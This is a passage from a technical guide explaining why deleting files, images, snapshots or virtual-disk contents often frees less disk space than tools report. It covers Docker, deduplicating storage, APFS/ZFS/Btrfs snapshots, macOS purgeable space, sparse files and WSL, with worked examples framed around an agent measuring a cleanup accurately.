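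That summary also lists 11.63 MB as "reclaimable", which looks too high. The two alpine images occupy 9.60 MB together and have to stay while the containers exist, so removing the other three images would free about 6.83 MB. The 4.80 MB difference matches the size of alpine:3.3, so the command appears to have subtracted only the unique sizes of the images in use. An agent that reported the reclaimable figure would have overstated the space freed by 70 per cent.

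Red Hat's *Deleting a container image does not free up the full amount* gives a larger example. Someone used podman, a program similar to Docker, to remove an image listed at 2.65 GB. Available space rose by 18 MiB, from 20,181 to 20,199 MiB, which is less than 1 per cent of the listed size. Shared layers are the most likely reason, but the example doesn't show which other images held them, and Red Hat marks the solution as unverified.

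Deleting files inside an image or container can also free no disk space. Docker gives the example of a build script that compiles a program in one step and deletes a cache folder in a later one. The deletion creates a new layer that hides the folder, but the layer below still contains it, so it still counts towards the image's size. To make the image smaller, the agent has to change the build so that the cache never ends up in a finished layer.

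The same thing happens in a running container, which has a thin writable layer on top of the image. When a program deletes a file that came with the image, the container hides the file with a marker called a whiteout. Docker's description of this for AUFS, an older way of storing layers, explains that the original stays in the image because the image's layers are read-only. An agent working inside a container could therefore delete 2 GB of image files and gain no space. Deleting files that the container itself created does free their blocks, because those files are in the writable layer.

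Operations that look harmless, such as changing the permissions of a file from a container image or creating a hard link to it, can use more space by copying the whole file into the writable layer. In a test by pnpm, the package store was part of the image, and installing 2,074 packages through hard links copied about 36,700 files, or 366 MB, into the writable layer, even though the installer's message that it had hard-linked the packages was accurate.

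Containers that start from the same image also share its layers. In Docker's example, five containers each have a "virtual" size of 7.75 MB, which adds up to 38.75 MB. Because they have written no data of their own, deleting all five would free almost no space as long as the image remained. New installations of Docker Engine 29.0 and later store images differently but still build them from layers. On a Mac or Windows PC, Docker may also keep everything inside a virtual disk file, so space freed inside that file can take longer to become available on the main disk.

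### Deduplicated storage

Programs set up hard links, clones and layers deliberately, whereas a storage system with deduplication finds repeated data on its own. It compares incoming data with what it already holds and stores only the parts it lacks, so files with no obvious connection can share blocks.

Dell's Data Domain, a storage system for backups, recovers the space from deleted files in a separate cleaning process and displays a "Cleanable GiB" figure in advance. Dell's document *Data Domain* calls this figure purely an estimate. When the system first stores a file, it records how much new data the file added. The cleanable figure is the sum of these amounts for all files deleted since the last cleaning, even if other files now use the same data.

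Dell works through an example with five files of 100 GB each. Because they have much in common, they occupy only 201 GB in total:

1. An administrator deletes the first file, which added 100 GB when the system stored it.
2. The administrator copies the remaining four files with a fast method that stores only references to their data.
3. The administrator deletes three of the four originals, which had added another 100 GB between them.
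4. The system now shows 200 GiB as cleanable, but cleaning recovers only 25 GiB. (The example treats GB and GiB as equal.)

The copies still need all the data from those three originals, and the remaining files and copies also use 75 GB of the first file. After the cleaning, the system still showed 200 GiB as cleanable, so an agent that relied on this figure might run it again without freeing any space.

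The estimate can also be too low. Since version 7.7, the system's software has included a command, `filesys cleanable-space calculate`, that gives a much better figure by carrying out every step of a cleaning except removing data. In one test, it found 88.1 GiB of cleanable space, while the estimate was 41.9 GiB. The command took almost ten minutes in that test, and Dell advises against running it regularly. The result becomes inaccurate as backups arrive and files or snapshots are deleted, so an agent should run the command shortly before cleaning.

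## Snapshots that keep deleted data

Clones and image layers share blocks among files that still exist, while a snapshot also keeps the blocks of files deleted after it was taken. Backup programs and operating systems make snapshots automatically, so a user may have a day's worth of them without knowing it.

### Copy-on-write

Traditional filesystems usually change a file by writing new data over the old blocks. APFS, Btrfs and ZFS (a filesystem common on servers and network storage) use copy-on-write, which means they write the new data to unused blocks and then update the file's record to point there. The old blocks become free if nothing else refers to them.

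This makes a snapshot quick to create. The Eclectic Light Company's *snapshots* (2026) explains that APFS copies the volume's metadata, which is fairly small, and leaves the file data where it is. The snapshot takes up more space as files change, because the filesystem has to keep old blocks that it would otherwise free. The Eclectic Light Company's *Take control of snapshots* (2026) traces this with a file of four blocks:

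| Event | Blocks in the current file | Blocks that only the snapshot needs | Total in use |
|---|---|---|---:|
| macOS makes a snapshot | 01, 02, 03, 04 | None | 4 |
| The user edits the second half | 01, 02, 05, 06 | 03, 04 | 6 |
| The user deletes the file | None | 01, 02, 03, 04 | 4 |

Deleting the file frees only blocks 05 and 06, although du would have counted four blocks for it just beforehand. If the user had never edited the file, deleting it would have freed nothing.

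For the same reason, work meant to save space can use more of it. If an agent compresses a 30 GB log to 3 GB and deletes the original while a snapshot still holds it, the disk ends up with 3 GB less free space. Truncating the log instead of deleting it doesn't free the space either, because the snapshot still refers to the old blocks.

Deleting a file created after the latest snapshot frees its blocks at once. The same rm command may therefore free all the space used by a build folder created ten minutes ago and none of the space used by a download from last month.

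### Why a snapshot has no fixed size

Suppose a system takes a snapshot at noon on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday. By Thursday evening, the user has deleted four files:

| File | Size | Created | Deleted | Snapshots that hold it |
|---|---:|---|---|---|
| A | 10 GB | Before Monday | Monday evening | Monday |
| B | 5 GB | Monday evening | Tuesday evening | Tuesday |
| C | 20 GB | Before Monday | Tuesday evening | Monday, Tuesday |
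| D | 30 GB | Before Monday | Thursday | All three |

The four files still occupy 65 GB. How much of it comes back depends on which snapshots go:

| Snapshots deleted | Space freed |
|---|---:|
| Monday | 10 GB |
| Tuesday | 5 GB |
| Wednesday | 0 GB |
| Monday and Tuesday | 35 GB |
| Monday and Wednesday | 10 GB |
| Tuesday and Wednesday | 5 GB |
| All three | 65 GB |

Deleting Tuesday's snapshot frees 5 GB if it is deleted first, or 25 GB if Monday's is already gone. Deleting Wednesday's alone frees nothing, but file D's 30 GB stays in use until that snapshot is deleted too. The three individual savings add up to 15 GB, less than a quarter of what deleting all three snapshots frees.

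Disk Utility lists a private size and a cumulative size for each snapshot. The Eclectic Light Company's *Understanding snapshot data in Disk Utility* (2021) describes the private size as data that only this snapshot refers to, which is roughly what deleting it would free. The cumulative size covers the snapshot and all earlier ones. On those definitions, the private sizes in the example would be 10, 5 and 0 GB, and the cumulative sizes 10, 35 and 65 GB. One real Time Machine snapshot had a private size of 15.2 MB and a cumulative size of 22.69 GB.

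An agent that works only through commands may not be able to read either figure. According to the same article, the command `diskutil apfs listSnapshots` gives some of the information in Disk Utility's list, but not the sizes. The agent can use it to learn that snapshots exist and when macOS made them.

Deleting snapshots may free more space than their sizes suggest. The Eclectic Light Company describes deleting 9.8 GB of snapshots from a Mac, after which its free space rose by 31.74 GB, from 164.81 to 196.55 GB. This measure of free space is one of several estimates that macOS provides, which differ in ways explained below. Blocks shared among the snapshots may account for part of the difference, since no snapshot's private size includes them.

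### ZFS, Btrfs and Windows

ZFS shows more clearly than APFS how much space snapshots hold. The USEDSNAP column of `zfs list -o space` gives the space that deleting every snapshot of a dataset (a filesystem within a larger storage pool) would free. Each snapshot also has its own "used" figure, which covers only the data unique to it. For the example above, USEDSNAP would be 65 GB, and the snapshots' "used" figures would be 10, 5 and 0 GB.

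ZFS can also preview a deletion. If the dataset were named tank/data, this command would report that deleting the first two snapshots would reclaim 35 GB:

```
zfs destroy -nv tank/data@monday%tuesday
```

The percent sign selects a range of snapshots, -v prints the amount, and -n prevents the deletion. Without -n, the same command deletes both snapshots, so an agent should check the command before running it.

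Btrfs stores each snapshot as a subvolume, a separate directory tree that users can normally browse. du can count each of these trees in full, so three snapshots of a 100 GB subvolume may appear to add 300 GB. If an administrator has turned on quota groups, `btrfs qgroup show` shows how much data each subvolume refers to and how much of that is exclusive to it. Btrfs has no direct equivalent of the ZFS preview, but an administrator can place several snapshots in one higher-level quota group, and the group's exclusive figure then shows how much space deleting all of them would free.

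On both filesystems, the command that deletes a snapshot can return long before the space is freed. A snapshot may refer to millions of blocks, and the filesystem has to find the ones that nothing else uses. Btrfs removes the snapshot from view and reclaims its space in a background process. `btrfs subvolume sync`, given the filesystem's path, waits for that process to finish. On ZFS, the pool property `freeing` shows how much space is still to be reclaimed, and `zpool wait -t free` waits until it reaches zero. An agent that runs `df` as soon as the deletion command returns may see only part of the gain.

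Windows uses shadow copies for restore points and some backups. Unlike with an APFS snapshot, deleting a file usually frees its space at once, because Windows saves the old contents only when a program is about to overwrite a block that a shadow copy needs. It copies them to a separate storage area, normally on the same volume, so new files written into the freed space can make that area grow. If an agent frees 40 GB and the user then starts to fill it, the disk may run out of room well before the user has written 40 GB. The command `vssadmin list shadowstorage` shows how much space the area uses and its maximum size. When the area reaches that maximum, Windows deletes the oldest shadow copies.

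### Where a Mac's snapshots come from

Most snapshots on a Mac come from Time Machine, Apple's backup program. Apple's *About Time Machine local snapshots* says that Time Machine saves a snapshot of the startup disk about every hour and keeps it for 24 hours. These local snapshots are stored on the Mac rather than on the backup disk.

On that schedule, a file that has been on the disk for more than a day is in about 24 snapshots, the newest less than an hour old. If an agent deletes the file at noon, its blocks may remain in use until nearly noon the next day, and deleting 23 of the 24 snapshots would free none of those blocks.

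Excluding a folder from Time Machine's backups doesn't keep it out of the snapshots, because APFS always takes a snapshot of the whole volume. In the Apple support forum post *Time Machine local snapshots using up all disk space*, cjp987 (2025) described editing 13 to 26 GB video files in an excluded folder and then deleting them. Free space stayed at about 15 GB no matter how many files the user deleted. Deleting the snapshots raised it to about 200 GB, but it later fell back to 15 GB as new snapshots captured more large files.

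Snapshots were only part of the cause in this case. A day later about 90 GB was missing again, but the one remaining snapshot held only about 10 GB. The user found the large videos in the ClonedFiles folder of a cache used by iCloud Drive, Apple's online storage service. An agent that finds a snapshot on a full disk shouldn't assume that the snapshot accounts for all the missing space.

Time Machine also keeps a snapshot of the last successful backup until the disk needs the space, and this one has no 24-hour limit. nelson.cloud's *failed time machine backups fill up your internal drive too* (2026) shows what can happen when backups stop working. The external backup disk had filled up in March, and the snapshot from 15 March was still on the Mac on 30 July. By then it held 226 GiB of data that the user had deleted or changed. The author checked df before and after deleting it:

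| Reading from df | Used | Available |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before | 974 GiB | 861 GiB |
| After | 748 GiB | 1.1 TiB |

macOS had marked the snapshot as purgeable, but with 861 GiB available it had no need to purge it. An agent cleaning this disk in June could have deleted 100 GB of old files and seen no gain, and the usual 24-hour wait wouldn't have changed that.

macOS makes another snapshot before it installs a system update. The operating system itself also runs from a snapshot, the Signed System Volume, which macOS creates during installation and seals so that it can detect any change. This one is not a candidate for a cleanup. *Mac-Tipp*, a German guide to deleting local snapshots, warns readers to select only those that Time Machine made.

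Backup programs from other companies can also make snapshots. Apple requires these programs to manage their own snapshots, so how long each one stays depends on the program and its settings.

### The shared container and purgeable space

On an APFS disk, several volumes can share one container and its free space. If a container has 50 GB free, each of its four volumes may show 50 GB available, but the total is still 50 GB. FileWave's *Understanding Free Space on APFS Volumes* therefore warns against adding these figures together.

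On the startup disk, the Data volume holds the user's files, and the VM volume holds memory contents that macOS has moved to disk. The two volumes share free space, so if macOS moves 4 GB to the VM volume during a cleanup, the available space on the Data volume falls by 4 GB. An agent should read the used figure from /System/Volumes/Data, because `df /` describes the sealed system volume, where usage barely changes.

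macOS adds another layer of accounting on top of APFS. Apple's *Get detailed information about a disk in Disk Utility on Mac* defines purgeable space as space that macOS can free when needed by removing files, and adds that users can't remove these files manually. That definition fits caches better than snapshots, which users can delete in Disk Utility. However, The Eclectic Light Company's *Aren’t snapshots purgeable?* points out that Apple's own tmutil command describes local snapshots as purgeable. The article gives this formula for a volume:

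capacity = available + (used − purgeable)

Unlike df's "available" figure, Apple's includes purgeable space that still holds data. If a 100 GB volume has 94 GB used and all of it is purgeable, the volume can show 94 GB used and 100 GB available at the same time.

A background service with the confusing name "deleted" manages this space. The Eclectic Light Company's *Caches and purging in macOS Tahoe* (2026) describes what happens when a copy needs more room than the disk has free:

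1. The service asks each component that manages purgeable data, such as Time Machine, how much it could release on that volume.
2. It adds up the answers and checks whether the total would be enough.
3. If so, it tells the selected components to purge their data, in several rounds if necessary.

The Eclectic Light Company's *Ventura space management* (2023) found that snapshots came last in this order, after the caches. Snapshots from third-party backup programs may not be included. The Eclectic Light Company's *Where does macOS get its volume free space figures from?* (2023) reports that the service can't purge them.

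Purging can also happen when the disk has plenty of room, especially during a macOS update. If an update overlaps with an agent's cleanup, some of the measured gain may come from the purging.

### Several figures for one disk

A Mac can give at least six answers to the question of how much space is left:

| Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|
| df, available | Unused space |
| Disk Utility, free | Unused space |
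| Disk Utility, available | Unused space plus purgeable space |
| Finder, available | Unused space, sometimes with purgeable space added |
| "Important" capacity | An estimate for data that the user has asked to store |
| "Opportunistic" capacity | A lower estimate for data that an app downloads in advance |

The last two are values that apps can request from macOS. Apple's developer guidance, *Checking Volume Storage Capacity*, says to use the first for a video the user is about to watch, and the second for a new episode of a series the user may want later.

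Free and available space can differ greatly. In *What is "purgeable" data, and can I safely delete it?* (2025), the owner of a MacBook Air reported that Disk Utility showed 81.56 GB free and 252.79 GB available, of which 171.22 GB was purgeable. An agent checking for 100 GB of room would find too little if it used the free figure and enough if it used the available figure.

Free-space figures from a single Mac can also be hard to reconcile. The Eclectic Light Company's *What is purgeable disk space?* (2023) gives readings from another Mac. The Finder showed 227.83 GB available, including 83.71 GB purgeable, but the "important" capacity was 144.12 GB and the "opportunistic" capacity was 131.77 GB. *Purgeable Disk Space* (2025) reports that Disk Utility also showed about 144 GB free. The Finder listed another 852 GB as used, so its figures added up to 1.08 TB on a 1 TB disk.

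An outdated reading may explain some of the Finder's errors. In a 2023 test on a virtual machine, when the Trash was emptied, the Finder triggered a recalculation of macOS's purgeable space, which took 1.3 seconds. The Finder didn't appear to collect the new figures afterwards, and opening its information window for a volume didn't make it request them either.

Apple's mobile devices show a similar spread. In *Which storage capacity key should be used for offline video downloads*, a developer reported that an iPhone's settings showed about 142 GB free, while the "important" capacity was about 132 GB and the plain available capacity about 56 GB. On an iPad the developer had deliberately filled, the same three figures were 215, 197 and 157 MB. The developer suggested that the figures converge because a full device has little left to purge. On a Mac, however, a large snapshot can keep them far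 apart even when the disk is almost full, as the August 2026 tests show.

An agent's cleanup can appear to have worked or failed depending on which figure the agent uses. If it deletes 40 GB that a snapshot still holds, df shows no gain, but Disk Utility may show 40 GB more available. Disk Utility's figure is right only if macOS can release the space when the user needs it.

### Two tests of automatic release

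The Eclectic Light Company tested this twice in August 2026 on macOS 26.6.2. Both times, it filled most of a volume, made a snapshot, deleted the files, and then copied in a new file that would fit only if macOS purged the snapshot.

The first test used an external disk with a 100 GB container and two volumes. The tester copied 94.8 GB of large files to TestVolume1, which left 5.08 GB free in the container. After making snapshots of both volumes with `tmutil localsnapshot`, the tester moved the files to the Trash and emptied it.

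Both volumes now looked empty, but Disk Utility showed inconsistent figures for TestVolume1. Sometimes it showed 5.08 GB available and only 549 KB purgeable, as if nobody had deleted anything. At other times it showed 100.06 GB available, with 94.8 GB counted as both used and purgeable. The Finder's information window didn't show purgeable space in either case.

The tester then tried to copy a 12.89 GB file to TestVolume2, and the Finder blocked the copy because the disk was too full. The purgeable space belonged to TestVolume1, and macOS looks for purgeable data only on the volume receiving the file. But the two volumes share their free space, so purging the snapshot would have made room on both.

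Copying the same file to TestVolume1 normally made macOS purge the snapshot, after which both volumes had 86.98 GB available. But at least twice, macOS refused this copy too.

The Eclectic Light Company's *The Finder confuses with wildly inaccurate figures for available space* describes an earlier run of this test, in which the copy to the first volume worked but the second volume had the same problem.

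The second August test, which The Eclectic Light Company's *Why can purging snapshots fail?* describes, looked into the refusals. The tester created two containers of about 100 GB on an external SSD, each with two volumes, and nearly filled one volume in each. Time Machine then made its own snapshots of all four volumes, and the tester added another set about five minutes later. After deleting the large files, the tester followed the figures for both containers:

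| Time since deletion | First container | Second container |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 minute | "Important" capacity 100 GB, "opportunistic" 3.9 GB, free space 5.19 GB | No change |
| About 9 minutes | "Important" 100 GB, "opportunistic" 98.78 GB | No change |
| 24 minutes | macOS refuses to copy a large file | |
| 29 minutes | Disk Utility shows 94.88 GB purgeable | |
| About 31 minutes | macOS purges the snapshots and copies the file | |
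| 36 minutes | | Still no purgeable space |

The system log showed why the copy failed at 24 minutes. When the "deleted" service queried how much space it could purge, Time Machine's component returned zero bytes, although its snapshots held 94.9 GB. The service therefore calculated that there wasn't enough room. At 31 minutes the same component returned the correct figure, and the purge went ahead.

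Once it started, the purge took less than 7 seconds and raised free space from 5.19 to 100.06 GB. macOS needed only another 7.71 GB for the copy but released more than twelve times that amount. The block rule would predict this because both snapshots held the same large files, so the space those files occupied could become free only after both snapshots were removed.

The "important" capacity was a poor guide to what a user could store. It had shown 100 GB for more than 20 minutes when macOS refused to copy a 13 GB file. An agent that calculated its gain from that reading would have reported freeing about 95 GB.

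Apple's account is much more reassuring. It says the Mac counts the space used by snapshots as available storage, and users don't need to think about it because snapshots don't use the space needed for copying files or installing software. Time Machine deletes them automatically as they age or as the Mac needs room. The successful purges partly support this, since macOS found and released the space without help. But a copy that fails because of snapshots contradicts Apple's account. Apple also says Time Machine stores snapshots only on disks with plenty of free space, yet in the second test it made them on volumes in containers that were about 95 per cent full.

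One tester ran the tests on external disks set up to be nearly full, so they show that automatic release can fail but not how often it does on ordinary Macs. The forum case above suggests that the problem isn't limited to test disks, although that Mac ran a much older version of macOS and also had trouble with iCloud Drive. Apple has also released newer versions of macOS since 26.6.2. The question was still open in November 2026, when The Eclectic Light Company called the current explanation of purgeable space "untenable".

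Until there is better evidence, it is safest to treat purgeable space as space the user may get back, and to leave it out of any figure for space already freed.

### Deleting a snapshot by hand

A user who can't wait for macOS to purge snapshots can delete them in Disk Utility or with `tmutil deletelocalsnapshots`. The Eclectic Light Company recommends doing this when space is short. As with Btrfs and ZFS, the space may come back after a delay, because APFS frees the blocks of large items through a separate mechanism. In the August test it came back in seconds, but a snapshot that covers millions of files could take longer.

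Snapshots are read-only, so nobody can remove one large video from a snapshot and keep the rest. Deleting a snapshot can't be undone, and the user can no longer use it to restore older versions of files or return the whole volume to its earlier state. Backups on an external disk are unaffected, so the loss is small if a recent backup exists there and much greater if backups have been failing for months, as in the nelson.cloud case.

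Files that the agent has just deleted are at particular risk, because the snapshot that keeps their blocks in use may also hold the only remaining copy. If the agent deleted the wrong folder, the user can still recover it from the snapshot, unless the agent has also deleted the snapshot to free the amount of space it reported.

Removing the most recent Time Machine snapshot may also force the next backup to copy the entire Data volume, because Time Machine compares the volume with that snapshot to work out what has changed. The Eclectic Light Company therefore advises deleting only older snapshots.

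That advice doesn't help immediately after a cleanup. If the latest snapshot dates from before the agent deleted the files, it still holds all of them, and deleting every older snapshot frees none of their space. The user can instead let Time Machine complete another backup, which creates a new snapshot without the deleted files, and then delete all the earlier snapshots.

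## Sparse files, compression and virtual disks

Deleting a file can free much less space than its listed length, even if it shares no blocks with other files. This happens with sparse files, such as the truncated log described earlier, whose empty stretches take up no blocks. On many computers the largest sparse files are virtual disks, which hold everything stored in a virtual machine. Virtual disks also cause a different error, because an agent that frees space inside one may free none on the real disk.

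### How a file can be longer than its blocks

Because the inode stores a file's length separately from its blocks, a program can set the length to 100 GB without writing any data. The filesystem allocates blocks only for the parts the program writes, and the rest reads as zeros.

The Eclectic Light Company's *Sparse disk images in virtual machines* (2023) gives two ways to create a sparse file on a Mac. Apple's example code for virtual machines calls ftruncate, which sets a file's length. The command `dd if=/dev/zero of=Disk.img bs=1m count=0 seek=10240` creates a file 10 GiB long without copying any data.

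On Linux, these commands create a 100 GB disk image and write 12 GB of random data at its start:

```
truncate -s 100GB disk.img
dd if=/dev/urandom of=disk.img bs=1MB count=12000 conv=notrunc
```

With blocks of 4,096 bytes, and ignoring a little metadata, the usual commands then give these sizes:

| Command | Measures | Bytes |
|---|---|---:|
| ls -l disk.img | Apparent size | 100,000,000,000 |
| du --apparent-size -B1 disk.img | Apparent size | 100,000,000,000 |
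| du -B1 disk.img | Allocated size | 12,000,002,048 |

The extra 2,048 bytes are the unused half of the last block. Deleting the image frees about 12 GB, so an agent that reported the length from `ls` would overstate the space freed more than eightfold. On a Mac, `du -A` reports apparent size.

Real disk images can be just as sparse. The Eclectic Light Company's *Lightweight VMs are sparse files, and how to keep them compact* (2023) reports a 128.85 GB image that took up 15.89 GB on disk and a 21.47 GB image that took up 1.58 GB. Deleting both would free 17.47 GB, though their listed sizes total 150.32 GB.

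Agents often look for large files with a command such as `find / -size +10G`, which selects by apparent size. A nearly empty disk image can therefore look like the largest file found. If a program moves the image to another disk and writes its empty stretches as real zeros, the new file takes up its full apparent size. The Eclectic Light Company warns that clumsy copying can make a file that occupied a few megabytes occupy tens of gigabytes.

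### Compression

Some filesystems compress files as they store them and expand them when a program reads them. If a 10 GB log takes up 2 GB in compressed form, deleting it frees 2 GB. Replacing the log with a 1.5 GB gzip file frees only 0.5 GB, although the file lengths differ by 8.5 GB.

On ZFS, du normally shows the smaller, compressed size. On Btrfs, it shows the uncompressed size, and a separate program called compsize shows how much space the data occupies. On a Mac, the Finder's "on disk" figure takes compression into account. The Eclectic Light Company found Apple's Pages application listed at 651 MB but taking up 434.5 MB, a gap that probably has the same causes as the one for Xcode.

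### How deleted data leaves a virtual disk

The operating system inside a virtual machine is called the guest, and the real computer is the host. The guest treats its virtual disk as an ordinary disk and puts a filesystem on it. The host usually stores the whole disk as one large file.

When an agent deletes a file in the guest, the guest's filesystem marks the blocks as free in its own records but leaves the old data in place. The host can't detect that the data is no longer needed, so the disk file stays the same size.

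The guest can send a discard command to mark disk blocks that no longer hold useful data. Engineers developed the command for solid-state drives, where it is usually called TRIM. The virtualisation software receives the command and can release the matching parts of the disk file. The host's filesystem then frees those blocks, unless something else on the host still refers to them.

Suppose a guest holds 50 GB of files, its disk file also occupies 50 GB, and an agent deletes 30 GB inside the guest:

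| Event | Used space in the guest | Allocated size of the disk file | Gain on the host |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before the deletion | 50 GB | 50 GB | 0 |
| The agent deletes 30 GB | 20 GB | 50 GB | 0 |
| The guest sends discard commands, and the software releases the space | 20 GB | 20 GB | 30 GB |
| The same, but a host snapshot keeps the old blocks | 20 GB | 20 GB | 0 |

The guest can use the 30 GB for new files immediately after the deletion, but the host gains no free space until the later steps succeed.

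The process can stop at any of these layers. The guest may not send discards, or may send them only weekly. The virtualisation software may ignore them. Some disk files can reuse a discarded region for new guest data but stay the same length until someone compacts them. Fixed virtual disks, which Microsoft distinguishes from expandable ones, take up their maximum size from the start, so deleting files inside them normally frees no space on the host.

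A Linux guest can send discards for all its free space with the command fstrim, which prints how much it trimmed. That figure is another unreliable measure of the space freed. In the forum thread *Docker Desktop WSL2*, a Windows user ran fstrim on a virtual disk stored on a 128 GB drive. The command reported 990 GB trimmed, but the disk file didn't shrink. fstrim had counted the free space in a virtual disk with a maximum size of about 1 TB, and most of that free space had never taken up room on the drive.

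### Docker Desktop on a Mac

Docker's containers need a Linux kernel, so Docker Desktop, the version for personal computers, runs them in a virtual machine. On a Mac, it keeps all images and containers in one disk file, normally called Docker.raw. In Docker's example, this file has a maximum size of 64 GB but occupies only 2,333,548 KB, or about 2.4 GB. The command `ls -klsh Docker.raw` shows the allocated size first, then the maximum size.

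A virtual disk file's maximum size is easily mistaken for the space it uses. In *Docker Desktop (Mac) ignoring the disk usage limit I specified in Settings*, a user deleted a 34 GB Docker.raw file, let Docker create a new one, and found that it was also 34 GB. Docker showed 5.85 GB used and a limit of 31.32 GB. If that limit is in GiB, it equals 33.6 GB, so the user was probably reading the maximum size both times, which would not measure how much space the deletion freed.

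According to Docker, the Mac gets space back from Docker.raw within a few seconds after a user deletes images. Disk files in an older format, named Docker.qcow2, take a few minutes. Docker adds that only deleting images frees space in this way, and that deleting files inside a running container doesn't do so automatically. In that case, the user can request a reclaim with this command:

```
docker run --privileged --pid=host docker/desktop-reclaim-space
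```

Other descriptions are less optimistic. Dash0's *How to Clean Up Docker Disk Space* says the file doesn't shrink automatically on either Mac or Windows. Mole's *How to clean up Docker Mac* says the timing depends on the Docker version and the type of disk file. Both come from companies with products to sell, and Docker knows its own software best, but an agent can check for itself by running `du` on Docker.raw before and after the cleanup.

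Dash0's remedy, lowering the size limit in Docker's settings or using the reset option, is risky. Docker warns that lowering the limit deletes the current disk file, along with every container and image in it. That would free a lot of space, but an agent shouldn't do it as a routine step after a prune.

The gap between guest and host disk use can be large even when nobody has deleted much. *Config options to reduce Docker.raw for docker sandboxes on Docker Desktop* concerns Docker's sandboxes, which are small virtual machines for coding agents. One sandbox for OpenAI's Codex agent took up 17.9 GB (17,070 MiB) on the Mac, but Docker's own count inside it was 2.27 GB. Another user got a disk file of about 10 GB with the same agent and suggested that unpacking the image was the cause. The disk file grows each time the guest writes temporary files, deletes them, and then puts its next files in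 a different part of the disk.

An agent in such a sandbox could delete everything it can see and count barely 2 GB as freed. Removing the whole sandbox from the Mac would free nearly 18 GB, if nothing else refers to those blocks.

### A prune of 35.27 GB that df didn't show

In 2022, the owner of a Mac with 16 GiB of disk space available ran `docker volume prune`. A Docker volume is a storage area that can outlast the container using it. The command then removed every volume that no container used, though by default it now removes only the unnamed ones. Its output ended with "Total reclaimed space: 35.27GB".

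That is 32.8 GiB, so df should have shown about 49 GiB available, but it still showed 16 GiB. The user had also uninstalled an 11 GB game, and df showed no gain from that either.

Four days later, after the laptop had sat unused, the picture was different:

| Reading from df -h | Used on the Data volume | Available |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before the prune | 422 GiB | 16 GiB |
| Just after the prune | 422 GiB | 16 GiB |
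| Four days later | 367 GiB | 67 GiB |

The user who reported the recovery didn't know what caused it, and nobody else established the cause. Another person attributed it to snapshots, and the evidence partly supports this. The game was an ordinary folder on the Mac, so a delay inside Docker can't explain why its space was missing too. A snapshot could have held both the game and the old blocks of Docker's disk file, and Time Machine's local snapshots would have expired within four days. But nobody in the discussion posted a list of the Mac's snapshots.

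Docker may have contributed too. According to its documentation, it returns space quickly after a user deletes images, but this user deleted volumes. The final gain of 51 GiB (about 55 GB) is also larger than the combined size of the volumes and the game, about 46 GB, so something else must have released space in those four days.

Running du on Docker's disk file just before and after the prune would have helped locate the space. If the file's allocated size had fallen by 35 GB while df stayed the same, something on the Mac was still holding the space, probably a snapshot. If the allocated size hadn't changed, the virtual disk had never released the space.

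Docker's total can mislead in other ways. A Mac user in *Docker hosed 15 characters* ran prune commands that reported restoring 150 GB "over and over". An agent that ran them twice and added the totals would have reported 300 GB. The user's Docker installation was failing in several ways, and macOS had warned that the disk was getting full.

### The Windows Subsystem for Linux

The Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL) runs Linux on a Windows PC. Its current version, WSL 2, uses a virtual machine and stores each installed Linux distribution in a disk file called ext4.vhdx. According to Microsoft's *How to manage WSL disk space*, this file grows automatically up to a default maximum of 1 TB. The guide explains how to raise the maximum but not how to shrink the file.

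Inside WSL, df shows the virtual disk's 1 TB maximum size even when the Windows drive is smaller. An agent might therefore see 900 GB available while drive C: is full. freeCodeCamp's *How to free up and automatically manage disk space for WSL* adds that the virtual disk files don't return unused space to Windows by default.

Microsoft's *Windows Subsystem for Linux September 2023 update* (2023) introduced sparse virtual disks, which were supposed to shrink automatically as users deleted files. Microsoft's *Advanced settings configuration in WSL* lists the setting, `sparseVhd`, as experimental and off by default. When it is on, it applies only to new disks. Existing disks need the command `wsl --manage <distro> --set-sparse true`.

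Kocsis's *in WSL2 with sparse vhd the storage usage does not shrink automatically* describes a sparse disk that failed to shrink. Windows then refused to compact it manually, with an error stating that the file "must not be sparse". Since version 2.5.6, WSL has required the option `--allow-unsafe` to make a disk sparse. An agent shouldn't add that option without asking, because the user could lose everything in the distribution if the disk file is damaged. WSL has changed since then, and Releasebot's *Docker Desktop Updates & Release Notes* mentions version 3.0.3, so the agent should check the installed version with `wsl --version` and read its current help text.

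The older method is to compact the disk file from Windows. Hanselman (2021), in *Shrink your WSL2 Virtual Disks and Docker Images and Reclaim Disk Space*, gives the order of work for Docker's disk:

1. Remove unneeded images and other data.
2. Quit Docker Desktop.
3. Run `wsl --shutdown`.
4. Run the PowerShell command Optimize-VHD on the disk file as an administrator.

Windows' diskpart program can do the last step instead. The order matters because compacting can remove only space that the guest has already released. Windows can't read the Linux filesystem inside the file, so running fstrim in the guest before shutting it down also helps. An agent running inside WSL can't carry out the whole procedure, because `wsl --shutdown` stops every running distribution, including the agent's own.

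### Docker Desktop on Windows

When Docker Desktop runs on WSL, current installations keep their data in a separate file, docker_data.vhdx. Docker's *Best practices* states that since version 4.34, Docker Desktop manages the size of this file itself and returns unused space to Windows.

Users of later versions report otherwise. In *Be careful with Docker Desktop 4.39.0 (from 4.38.0)*, a user reports deleting many junk files and then running Optimize-VHD, diskpart and fstrim. All three ran without an error, but the virtual disk file stayed the same size.

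The user with the 990 GB fstrim figure had Docker Desktop 4.71. Docker counted about 12.4 GB of data, but the disk file was about 15.9 GB and grew by roughly 1.5 GB with each update. Compacting it made no difference. Other users eventually helped find the reason. Docker Desktop was keeping the installation files of all its earlier versions inside the virtual disk. Because those files still existed, discarding unused blocks or compacting the disk could release little space, and `docker system prune` didn't remove them. Version 4.76 fixed this, but a forum member who tested it found that the disk file still didn't shrink automatically.

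These reports show that an agent can't infer a gain in free space on drive C: from Docker's documentation or from a command that finished without an error. They come from people who had problems, so they aren't evidence of how often Docker's automatic method fails.

Compacting a virtual disk by hand can recover a lot of space. Virtualization Howto's *Docker Desktop taking up too much disk space* describes a docker_data.vhdx file of about 261 GB that was still large after a prune, and reports that compacting it with diskpart reclaimed over 200 GB. An agent that stopped after the prune would have reported space freed inside the virtual disk, before Windows had regained most of the space.

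### Thin-provisioned and cloud volumes

Data centres have the same problem on a larger scale. With thin provisioning, a storage system presents a server with a volume of a certain size but assigns physical space only as the server writes data. A server might have a 1 TB volume for which the storage system has assigned 400 GB. If an agent deletes 100 GB, df on the server shows the gain at once, but the storage system still has 400 GB assigned until it receives discards and acts on them.

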